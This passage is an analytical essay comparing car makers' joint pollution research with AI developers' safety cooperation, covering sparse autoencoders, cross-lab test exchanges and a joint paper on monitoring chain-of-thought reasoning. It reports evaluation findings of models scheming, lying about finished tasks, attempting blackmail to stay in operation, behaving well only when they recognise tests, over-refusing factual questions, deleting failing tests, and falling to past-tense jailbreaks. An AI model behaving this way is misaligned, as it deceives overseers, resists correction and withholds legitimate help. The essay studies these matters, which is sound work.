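The argument depends on the advantage of 6 exceeding the cost of 4. If going first gained a company only 3, neither company would clean more, and they would have nothing to agree about. This is a problem for the American prosecutors, who wrote in their memorandum that car makers had little or no economic incentive to develop pollution controls, but also that sharing removed the incentive. However, the companies quarrelled over publicity, which suggests that they had something to gain from being first. One American Motors letter in the Congressional Record describes a General Motors proposal on publicity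 as what might be a "veiled threat" to Chrysler, which had met California's exhaust standard by modifying its engines.

A pool may also have reason to avoid research that shows regulators what is possible. Suppose one of four car makers could invent a device that would win it $30 million of its rivals' profit, after which the state would require the device on all cars at a cost of $20 million to each company. Acting alone, the inventor would gain $10 million. The four together would lose $80 million, because the $30 million only moves between them. As a pool, they would do better not to invent the device, even if it cost nothing to develop.

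In 1960, a visitor from the chemical company Du Pont reported that car makers had promised to fit any device California designated within a year. Under such a promise, one company's successful experiment could become an expense for all of them. This possibility adds an exception to the earlier result that joint budgets raise research on preventing harm whenever findings spill over. That result counted only the harm a finding prevents, not the rules it might lead to.

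### Technical merits and the role of regulation

General Motors argued that the joint programme began when no law required emission controls and buyers weren't asking for them. Regulators and companies also needed someone to find a reliable way to measure exhaust. According to Time's *Autos*, the government had encouraged the car makers to work together. The judge who approved the decree called the case "novel and unadjudicated".

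The programme's surviving list of reports supports part of this defence. An appendix to the 1982 judgment lists papers that the companies prepared or exchanged in about the last two years before the decree, including 80 from a panel on engines and vehicles and 67 from a panel on measuring exhaust. Laboratories planned to test the same cars in turn and compare their readings. Such replication is useful because a pollution limit means little if two laboratories measure the same car differently.

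The list also suggests that pooling did not limit the companies to one approach. They exchanged papers on catalytic converters, ceramic exhaust reactors, valve timing, canisters that trap fuel vapour and even steam-powered cars. Real thought the word "cooperative" was a euphemism, because Chrysler kept insisting on changing the engine while others favoured adding a device. But the list shows only what the companies discussed, and a short paper on steam power may have had little funding behind it. However varied their research was, the stronger complaint is that the companies coordinated when to use the technology they already had.

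Regulation changed the companies' incentive to wait. California required exhaust controls starting with the 1966 models. Car makers had said they needed until 1967, but found they could manage a year earlier after the state approved devices from outside suppliers. Federal standards followed for the 1968 models. According to General Motors, the standards for 1970 and 1971 cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by more than two thirds compared with cars from before 1968, and the limits then planned for 1975 would cut hydrocarbons by 97% and carbon monoxide by 91% from uncontrolled levels.

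This progress fits both sides' accounts. The joint programme may have prepared the technology that the law then required, or the companies may have had much of it ready and waited to use it. The quick change of date in California favours the second explanation for exhaust controls, but it doesn't show how early they could have been ready. The companies also supplied some of the data behind the federal standards, so measuring emissions jointly probably helped to raise the minimum standard, which joint timing had kept low.

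### AI safety as a cost and as a selling point

General Motors offered a simple test of whether competition would produce pollution controls. The controls made cars more expensive and could affect how engines ran, but did not help to sell cars. Only some AI safety work fits this description. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Safety work | Who suffers without it | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
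| Training a model to admit what it doesn't know | Mostly the customer | Helps |
| Stopping an agent from leaking or deleting a customer's files | Mostly the customer | Helps |
| Filtering requests for help with weapons | Mostly strangers | Hurts when it blocks legitimate users |
| Testing for hidden abilities before release | Customers and strangers | Delays sales, but may reassure cautious buyers |
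| Basic interpretability research | Depends on what it finds | Little direct effect |

If a joint target can act as a ceiling, developers should be most careful about setting one for the first two kinds of work, where customers already reward a developer that does better. Sharing test methods carries less risk, because each developer can still try to score higher than the others.

Filters against weapons research are closer to smog controls. A developer that blocks more dangerous requests pays for the filter, loses some legitimate biologists as customers, and mostly protects people who will never buy its product. Competition may produce very little of this work, so sharing the cost could be valuable. But developers might also agree to tell governments that nothing better is feasible. To prevent this, the 1969 decree barred joint statements to regulators about what the companies could achieve,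 unless the agency had asked for one in writing.

Pre-release tests fall between these cases, and their effect depends largely on how the pool reports the results. If developers agree on a pass mark of 90%, a developer that could reach 99% has little reason to fund the improvement. If they publish each model's score, customers such as banks and government departments can choose the higher-scoring model, which gives developers a reason to compete. The specifications for car parts in the European case also left room for competition, because they set a minimum that any company could exceed.

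The comparison with cars also has limits. A car maker lost little when a rival's cars polluted, while AI developers could all face restrictions after one developer's accident. The car makers also allegedly agreed to delay a pollution control while they kept selling cars without it. AI developers could instead agree to delay the source of the harm, by holding back a new model until a safeguard was ready.

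Joint bargaining could hurt outside suppliers in either industry. A juror in the American investigation asked about an inventor who accepted 10 cents per device from one car maker, and the association's patent manager confirmed that the inventor couldn't then charge the others more. A start-up that sells software for monitoring AI agents would be in the same position if all the frontier developers bargained together. It might decide the product wasn't worth building, and the developers would lose an approach that none had thought to try.

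## How much safety research at AI developers already overlaps

AI developers mostly plan their safety research separately, so they can unintentionally repeat each other's work. Car makers, by contrast, ran their exhaust research through joint committees from 1954. The best-documented case of overlap in AI safety is research on the sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features people can read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all worked on it in 2023 and 2024. They repeated a good deal of engineering, but they also learned something new from most of the repeated work.

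### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, one per artificial neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret the model one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One likely explanation is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

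Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three concepts: citations as (1, 0), Korean as (0, 1) and computer code as (0.7, 0.7). If the two neurons read (0.7, 0.7), the text could be code, or it could contain both citations and Korean. A sparse autoencoder settles this by favouring explanations that use few features. It approximates the activity x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where d is the direction of a feature, f is its strength (never below zero) and b is a fixed offset. In Anthropic's version, training minimises

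‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the error and the second is a penalty for using features. The code feature alone needs a strength of 1, while the citations and Korean features together need 1.4. Both options reproduce the activity exactly, so training favours the code feature because its penalty is smaller. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. To test the label, they turn the feature up or down and see whether the model's answers change as expected.

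### What three developers built

Working independently, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic did. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this parallel work in Anthropic's paper and included advice for others who wanted to train an autoencoder.

| Date | Developer | Model studied | Number of features |
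|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic | A one-layer model with 512 neurons | Up to 131,072 |
| May 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 34 million |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 16 million |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Three sizes of Gemma 2 | Over 30 million, across more than 400 autoencoders |

Anthropic's second study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), showed that the method worked on a commercial model. It found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, and deception. But about 65% of the features in its largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they never activated in ten million tokens.

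Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI largely solved that problem in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), reducing the share of dead features to 7%, partly by changing how training starts. Their autoencoder was half the size of Anthropic's largest but had more working features, about 15 million compared with 12 million. It still lost a lot of information. When they replaced GPT-4's activity in one layer with the autoencoder's approximation, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

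OpenAI announced its results 16 days after Anthropic's second paper. That is too little time to train an autoencoder on 40 billion tokens and write up the results, so the two projects must have overlapped for a while.

Google DeepMind built its autoencoders mainly for other people to use. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covered every layer of two models and selected layers of a third, and Google DeepMind released everything openly. Few universities could have afforded to repeat the project, because it used more than 20% of the computing power that had gone into training GPT-3.

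### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting when users were asking a model for help with something harmful. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that adds up the model's internal numbers using weights learned from labelled examples. They trained both tools on about 4,000 requests, then tested them on requests from other sources, including some disguised with tricks that weren't in the training data.

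The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new requests. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they were applied to the autoencoder's approximation instead of the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

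The autoencoders did help the team find a fault in its data. Harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a detector could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team fixed this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too.

Smith and colleagues recognised that one task is weak evidence against a whole method, and they gave more weight to the run of poor results from several groups. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler tools matched several apparent successes of autoencoders. But two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the Google DeepMind study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

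Google DeepMind then made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, and its team suggested that the field had invested too much in them. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well autoencoders reproduced a model's activity with few features. Its December 2025 paper, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, concluded that the team would have learned faster by testing whether autoencoders helped with a real task.

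### What each developer did next

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a result from Anthropic to explain why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed its priorities. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misbehaviour, but the model was often recognising the tests and behaving well because of that. Researchers compared the model's activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method, called steering.

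OpenAI kept using autoencoders to investigate why models misbehave. Training a model on bad advice in one narrow subject can make it behave badly in many others. OpenAI traced this effect in GPT-4o to what it called a "misaligned persona" feature. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* then examined features that the same training had weakened. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) described a better way to find the features responsible for a bad answer. One feature, linked to provocative language, ranked as the most likely cause of both general misbehaviour and agreeing with users when the model shouldn't.

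Google DeepMind didn't abandon autoencoders either. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, also from December 2025, introduced a larger set even though basic research on them was no longer a priority for the team. The new set covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. By May 2026, outside researchers were building on it in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

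Developers with access to the same negative results responded differently. In a joint project in 2025, a committee persuaded by the test on harmful requests might have ended OpenAI's work too. That test suited a linear probe because harmful requests are easy to label in advance. But OpenAI was looking for causes nobody had thought to label, and even Google DeepMind considers autoencoders useful for that.

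### Sorting the overlap

By the definition used earlier, little of this work was pure duplication.

| Work | Type of overlap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham's team and Anthropic, 2023 | Began as duplication, served as replication | Neither set out to check the other, but both found readable features |
| OpenAI on GPT-4, 2024 | Improvement | It had far fewer dead features and new tests of quality |
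| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Improvement | Outsiders could study a model without training their own autoencoders |
| Smith's and Kantamneni's teams, 2025 | Partial replication | They reached similar conclusions, but shared two authors |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's fellows, 2025 | Duplication cut short, then replication | The fellows stopped, but published what they had found |

The last row is the clearest case of duplication. In May 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme were looking for features behind the same kind of spreading misbehaviour that OpenAI was studying, and they stopped when they learned of OpenAI's work. By then they had found similar features in two smaller models, Llama and Qwen, so their early results showed that OpenAI's finding wasn't peculiar to GPT-4o. If they had known about OpenAI's project from the start, they could have chosen another question or planned a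 proper replication.

An autoencoder trained on Claude describes only Claude, so OpenAI couldn't have used Anthropic's to study GPT-4. But the developers could have shared the search for a good training method. To limit the active features, Anthropic penalized their total strength, OpenAI kept only a fixed number of the strongest, and Google DeepMind set a minimum strength for each feature. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind judged their own rule slightly better than the others. A pool could have compared all three in one set of experiments, and each member could then have used the best one on its own model.

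The three recipes count as one approach because the same weaknesses probably affect them all. If autoencoders discard information that matters for safety, changing how they limit the number of features may not recover it.

### What a second run can reveal

Repeating the same method on the same model can also produce new information. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders on identical data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting values. They matched each feature in one run with its closest counterpart in the other and counted the pair as shared only if it passed a strict similarity test.

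The two runs shared only 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and 42% on a much smaller model. Even with nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to understand. A feature from one run responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest counterpart in the other run responded to word fragments, often in foreign languages. On average, though, features that appeared in more runs were easier to interpret, so some unmatched features may be of little use.

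If two runs have 30% of their features in common, together they find 1.7 times as many distinct features as one run. A pool that cancelled the second run as duplicate work would keep only about 59% of the features the two would have found together, and would lose the evidence that the first list was incomplete. For example, a developer that looked for a deception feature in a single run and found none couldn't conclude that the model lacked one.

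How much the features overlap between training runs depends on how the autoencoders are built and trained. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that runs shared more than 90% of their features. These studies used smaller autoencoders that, like Anthropic's, penalized the total strength of feature activations. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between runs with that penalty than with OpenAI's method. Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, so comparisons within that collection can make the features look more stable than they are.

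A pool could do all of this without a second company by running two seeds. The extra computing time would cost much less than a second team. But a second team might also choose different data or a different test, and so catch mistakes that changing the seed would miss.

### Crowded and neglected approaches

Counts of published papers suggest that developers concentrate on a few approaches. Of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues surveyed, 50 (about 63%) were about human feedback or interpretability. The survey also named three approaches that had few or no papers and that companies had little reason to take up: multi-agent safety, which studies what happens when many AI systems interact; safety by design, which aims to build systems with guarantees from the start; and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem.

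That survey ended in July 2024, and model organisms are no longer so neglected. Google DeepMind describes an exercise in which one group gave a model a hidden goal and another group tried to discover it. The studies of models trained on bad advice are other examples.

Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the practical kind that Google DeepMind now favours. Both figures include people outside the developers, so they don't show how any one company divides its staff.

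Interpretability is a crowded field, but it isn't necessarily too large, since it covers many questions. A stronger sign of crowding than its size is that Google DeepMind's team, after building hundreds of autoencoders, thought the field had put too much effort into them. The team also urged other researchers to adopt its practical methods, which could lead to the same crowding if they all turn to steering and probes.

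Safety by design probably remains the largest gap. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that it may need scientific breakthroughs, in contrast to the steady refinement of human feedback. A developer would have to fund this work years before it could improve a product, and rivals could copy much of the result.

### Similar models and shared flaws

Safety research on one developer's model often helps with another's because the models are alike. Developers use similar network designs and train their models on much the same internet text to do the same basic task. A researcher who finds a way to interpret Gemma's internal activity can try the same method on Claude or GPT-4.

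The same similarity means a flaw in one model may be present in all of them. Training on bad advice caused wider misbehaviour in GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, three models from different companies. The similarity also let researchers find related features in all three with the same kind of tool.

Whether similarity makes the world safer depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose four developers each have a 10% chance of building a dangerous system.

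| | At least one system is dangerous | All four are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Their failures are independent | 34% | 0.01% |
| They all fail or succeed together | 10% | 10% |

Similar models are better if a single dangerous system can cause a catastrophe, because there are fewer separate chances of failure. But if people could switch off one bad system and rely on the others, it would be much better for the models to differ. For example, a hospital could respond to a fault in its model by switching to another developer's, but this would help only if the new model didn't have the same fault.

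This argument is about the models, but developers can build similar models and still use different safeguards. One safeguard may catch a fault that another misses, so a range of safety approaches matters more when models are similar.

### How findings travel

Developers learned about each other's work on autoencoders mostly from published papers. OpenAI used Anthropic's 2023 design as its baseline and followed Anthropic's method for deciding how large an autoencoder to train. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its April 2024 progress report took its format from Anthropic's monthly updates. Four months later, Gemma Scope used a method of starting training that both Anthropic and OpenAI had described earlier that year.

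Released tools save more work than papers do, because other developers don't have to rebuild them. OpenAI released a set of autoencoders for GPT-2, an older open model, along with the code for training them. Google DeepMind released autoencoders in both versions of Gemma Scope. But a developer that wants to study its own unreleased model still has to train new autoencoders.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Hoagy Cunningham led the independent paper of September 2023 and was an author of Anthropic's paper the following May. Callum McDougall, another author of that Anthropic paper, was leading Gemma Scope 2 at Google by 2025. Jeffrey Wu helped write OpenAI's autoencoder paper, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists him at Anthropic seven months later.

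News of a result can also spread through conversation. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". This probably helps developers whose staff live in the same city more than it helps those elsewhere.

### What keeps findings inside

The forum post collects accounts from current and former staff at all three developers. Its writer is confident that the developers don't share some of their safety research, but much less sure why. The simplest explanation is that writing a good paper takes time, and a team under pressure may prefer to fix its own model and move on.

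Developers may also have commercial reasons to keep safety research private. Customers may pay more for a model if its maker is the only one that can prevent a certain fault. If a safeguard works but costs too much to use, publishing it may lead people to ask why the developer hasn't adopted it. A developer that expects stricter laws could also withhold its methods to comply before its rivals. The post presents these as possible motives and doesn't show how often developers act on them.

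Accounts differ on how much of its safety work OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company hadn't published most of it. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's autoencoder paper, said that the company published most research relevant to extreme risks, though he added that his experience might be unusual. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems such as abuse and self-harm.

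Google DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to a Financial Times report cited in the post. Two Anthropic researchers said their company generally lets staff publish, but that teams weigh a paper's value against the effort it takes. Even Anthropic's detailed 2024 paper left out the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on some graphs, for safety and competitive reasons.

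Makers of self-driving cars seem to guard safety knowledge more closely than AI developers do. In an April 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which the post describes, people in the industry said that crash data gave their companies a competitive edge. Buyers already care whether a self-driving car crashes, so safety helps sell the cars. If AI customers start choosing models mainly by their safety, developers may publish less of what they learn.

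Secrecy causes duplication because each developer needs its own team to rediscover what the others know. It can also leave gaps, because university researchers may avoid an obvious problem if they assume developers are already working on it. The post also lists some possible benefits of secrecy. A team that has to do its own research may understand the result better and apply it more carefully, and its company has less time and money left for making models more powerful. A public mistake that shared research would have prevented can also increase pressure for better safety.

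### A rough range for the spillover

In the spending model, the effect of a joint budget depends on the spillover β. Trout argues that spillovers from safety research are considerable. Economists find that ideas and algorithms leak to competitors more often than other assets do, and exploratory research tends to leak most. But Trout also points out that much safety work makes small improvements to established techniques, and he gives no figure for β.

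A rough estimate needs three guesses. Let s be the share of safety research, by value, that a developer publishes. Let u be the share of the benefit of published work that a rival can use, and v the share of the benefit of unpublished work that reaches it anyway. Then

β = su + (1 − s)v.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share published (s) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Usable share of published work (u) | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
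| Share of unpublished work that leaks (v) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Spillover (β) | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The value of u is below 1 because a rival has to adapt a method to its own model and may get it late. If a finding stays useful for two years, rivals lose a quarter of the benefit to a six-month embargo. If it stays useful for only one year, they lose half. The value of v is set above zero because staff move between developers and talk to each other.

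A range from about 0.3 to 0.8 includes the threshold of one half, so it can't show whether a joint budget for all safety research would raise or lower spending. Separate estimates for different kinds of research are more useful. On the same guesses, β would be between 0.6 and 0.9 for published interpretability research and between 0.1 and 0.3 for secret misuse filters. These ranges lie on opposite sides of one half, so the model still makes opposite predictions for the two, at least where developers compete for customers on safety.

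The evidence behind these numbers is weak. Autoencoders are easy to trace because developers published so much about them, so spillovers from them are probably larger than usual. The evidence on secrecy comes mostly from a few people's accounts. Developers could improve the estimate by listing the safety methods in their current models and recording which ones they first learned from a competitor.

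## Joint tests, joint papers and common funds among AI developers

The developers that studied sparse autoencoders unintentionally repeated each other's work. They have also cooperated deliberately, by testing each other's models, signing a joint paper and paying into common funds for outside researchers. This cooperation seems to have added new work more often than it replaced existing work, though no developer has published figures on how much duplication was avoided. The funds probably did the most to widen the range of approaches, but they are small compared with what developers spend on their own research.

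### The exchange of tests in 2025

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on sale. OpenAI reached the Claude models through the public API, and each company relaxed some outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests.

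These terms limited what the companies could study. Testers could send requests and read the responses, but they couldn't examine a model's internal activity, which ruled out interpretability research. Anthropic also couldn't use its usual technique of writing the first words of a model's answer and letting the model continue, because OpenAI's API doesn't offer this to outsiders.

OpenAI's tests covered four areas, while Anthropic said it had looked for "sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, and supporting human misuse", according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The table gives some of the main results. Those from Anthropic's tests come from *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of its report.

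| Behaviour tested | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the operator's instructions when a user objects | OpenAI | Claude did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the rest |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini scored higher than Claude, partly because of grading errors |
| Inventing facts | OpenAI | Claude invented fewer, but refused up to 70% of questions |
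| Scheming, such as lying about a finished task | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did this least |
| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped far more readily than Claude or o3 |
| Confirming a user's delusions | Anthropic | Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most |
| Blackmail to stay in operation | Anthropic | Every model tried it in some invented scenarios |

eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* gives the same account of the misuse results. Neither company simply flattered itself. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of the behaviours it tested, and OpenAI put Claude first at keeping to the operator's instructions.

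Claude's refusals show why one number can mislead. OpenAI asked the models short factual questions with web search turned off. Opus 4 refused 62% of the music questions, answered about 19% correctly and got about 19% wrong. Sonnet 4 refused 81%, answered about 5% correctly and got about 14% wrong. Sonnet's extra refusals therefore removed many more right answers than wrong ones. With web search turned on, these questions were almost trivial for current models.

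### What each company learned

Most of Anthropic's findings were replication, and OpenAI described them as confirmation. OpenAI's own tests had suggested that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were more robust, and Anthropic's results supported this. The weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on.

A smaller part was new to OpenAI, namely Anthropic's tests for whistleblowing, "bizarre behaviour" and conversations about spirituality, which OpenAI didn't normally prioritise. Anthropic received a list of prompts that worked on Claude. The most effective trick was to put a harmful request in the past tense, asking how people used to do something. This worked even more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but mostly failed on o3. Claude also failed on a few harmful requests that used no trick, which OpenAI took as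 a sign of possible gaps in Anthropic's policies. It is unclear whether Anthropic already knew about these failures.

The past-tense trick exposed the same flaw in models that two developers had trained separately. Because o3 largely resisted the trick, Anthropic at least knew that a fix was possible.

### Flaws in the tests themselves

Some of the most useful findings were about the tests themselves. OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, for roughly 1,200 attempts per model. An AI grader scored every answer. When OpenAI's researchers read a large sample of the apparent failures, they concluded that grading mistakes accounted for most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked an answer as harmful when the model declined by steering the user towards something legitimate,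 which Claude did more often.

The scoring method magnified these mistakes. It averaged only the worst tenth of the results, or about 120 answers. If the grader wrongly marked 12 safe answers as complete failures, those errors would affect 1% of all answers but could lower the score by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

OpenAI had also written many of its tests by searching for prompts that beat its own models. Suppose two models are each vulnerable to a different random 10% of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that beat the first model, the first will fail every time and the second 10% of the time, although the two are equally robust. OpenAI acknowledged that this selection probably helped Claude on the test of operators' instructions.

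The scheming results are more puzzling, because the two companies' models scored almost the same overall even though OpenAI and the research group Apollo had developed almost all of the 13 scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They ran each scenario 100 times. The scenarios may have found weaknesses that both companies' models share. But an average over 13 scenarios can also hide differences between models. A model that schemes every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 7.7%, the same as a model that schemes 7.7% of the time in all of them. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model schemed rarely or never.

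Anthropic had a problem with grading, since it relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results. Its test software also didn't use OpenAI's API in the way OpenAI recommends, which may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage.

A company testing only its own models could easily miss such flaws. A grader that has learned one company's style of refusal will look accurate as long as it is used only on that company's models. If a pool adopted one grader for all its members, the same mistake could affect everyone's results. It would be safer for two members to grade the same answers with different graders and read the cases where the graders disagree, which costs much less than running two sets of tests.

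### Whether the exchange saved work

The saving depends on what each company would otherwise have done. Suppose a set of tests costs 10 to build and 1 to run on one company's models.

| | Each would have built both sets | Each would have built only its own |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without an exchange | 44 | 22 |
| Cost with an exchange | 24 | 24 |
| Effect | Saves 20 | Costs 2 and adds two sets of results |

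The right-hand column is probably closer to what happened. Both companies used tests they already had. OpenAI changed its tests as little as possible for the exercise and went on expanding them afterwards. Nothing suggests that either company cancelled a project because the other had covered its subject. The additional results took little extra work, though. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and thought that common software and standards would make another round easier.

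The exchange widened the range of tests more than the range of approaches. Each model faced questions that its own developer hadn't thought to ask, but all the tests worked by watching how a model behaves in staged situations. A model that recognises such situations and behaves well because of it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 later did, could pass both companies' tests. A deeper exchange might remove that weakness by letting the companies also read the internal activity of each other's models.

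### The second agreement

The two companies came close to another round in 2026, when they and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement. Each would have had API access to models the other was already selling, but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks, and *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, summarises the terms.

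The talks reached the contract stage before the companies gave up for unknown reasons, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting. As far as public reports show, no second exchange had taken place by early December 2026. In mid-September, however, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

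Ehsan suggests some reasons such deals are hard to sign. A tester learns where a rival's model fails, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy, a practice called distillation. Also, if a rival warns a company in writing about a flaw and the company releases the model anyway, anyone later harmed can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who had proposed a similar scheme, said the liability would be "enormous".

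The liability created by a rival's test could outweigh the benefit to the company. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival finds a flaw whose early repair would save the company $20 million, for an average benefit of $2 million. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that it finds a flaw the company can't fix in time and chooses to leave in place, adding $150 million to later damages, for an average cost of $3 million. The company is then better off refusing the test. The public would prefer the test, because outsiders most need to know about the second kind of flaw.

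A weakness in the argument is that a company's own tests also leave written records, so a rival's warning adds to the liability only if it reveals something new or is harder to explain away. The same worries about secrecy and liability also didn't stop the companies from going ahead in 2025. They may explain why a permanent contract is harder to agree than a one-off experiment, but they don't show why this contract failed.

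In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models through distillation. An attacker blocked by one developer can move on to another, so each benefits from the others' warnings, and sharing them reveals little about its own model. This is security work more than safety research, but it suggests that rivals share most easily when the threat comes from outside the group.

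### A joint paper on monitoring

The joint paper of July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), required less of its signatories. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps toward an answer. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, a person or a second model reading this can stop it. The paper called such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity, because future models might not reason in readable language.

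"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommended more research on monitoring models' reasoning. It asked developers to measure how well a monitor can follow each model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. It also said that monitoring was imperfect and should work alongside other safety methods.

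The paper has 41 authors.

| Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
| OpenAI | 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Apollo Research | 2 |
| Redwood Research | 2 |
| Nine others, with one each | 9 |

Just over half the authors worked at the three frontier developers, but the first two authors came from a government institute and a research group. Outsiders may find it easier to bring rivals together, since no company then has to join a competitor's project.

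By the evenness measure used earlier for research topics, the author list is as varied as if about seven institutions had contributed equally. But all the authors were recommending one approach, so a wide range of institutions is a poor guide to the range of approaches. The 41 signatures are also not 41 independent judgements, because many of the authors read the same papers and talk to each other.

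A joint statement can still help developers keep a safeguard that would lose them customers, which separate papers can't do. If models that reason without readable text turn out to be cheaper to run, a developer that keeps its reasoning readable would lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer to keep it. Each has less to lose by keeping its reasoning readable if it expects the others to do the same. This would commit companies to preserve a safeguard, unlike the car makers' alleged agreements to delay one. However, the paper only asked developers to consider the effects of their decisions, so a company that gave up readable reasoning wouldn't have broken a promise.

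### How far later work followed

Researchers responded to the request for measurements three months later with *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which proposed two inexpensive scores. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning includes the steps needed to reach the answer. Any capable language model can do the scoring with the paper's prompt, so a developer wouldn't have to invent its own method. The joint paper probably saved the most work here, since a common definition makes results comparable, but nobody has estimated how much.

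*Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) trained models directly to make their reasoning easier to monitor. The training helped both models that had become harder to monitor and models that hadn't. It is not yet known whether the gains survive further training. The paper also notes that recent models can do more without writing out any reasoning, which casts doubt on how long monitoring will remain useful.

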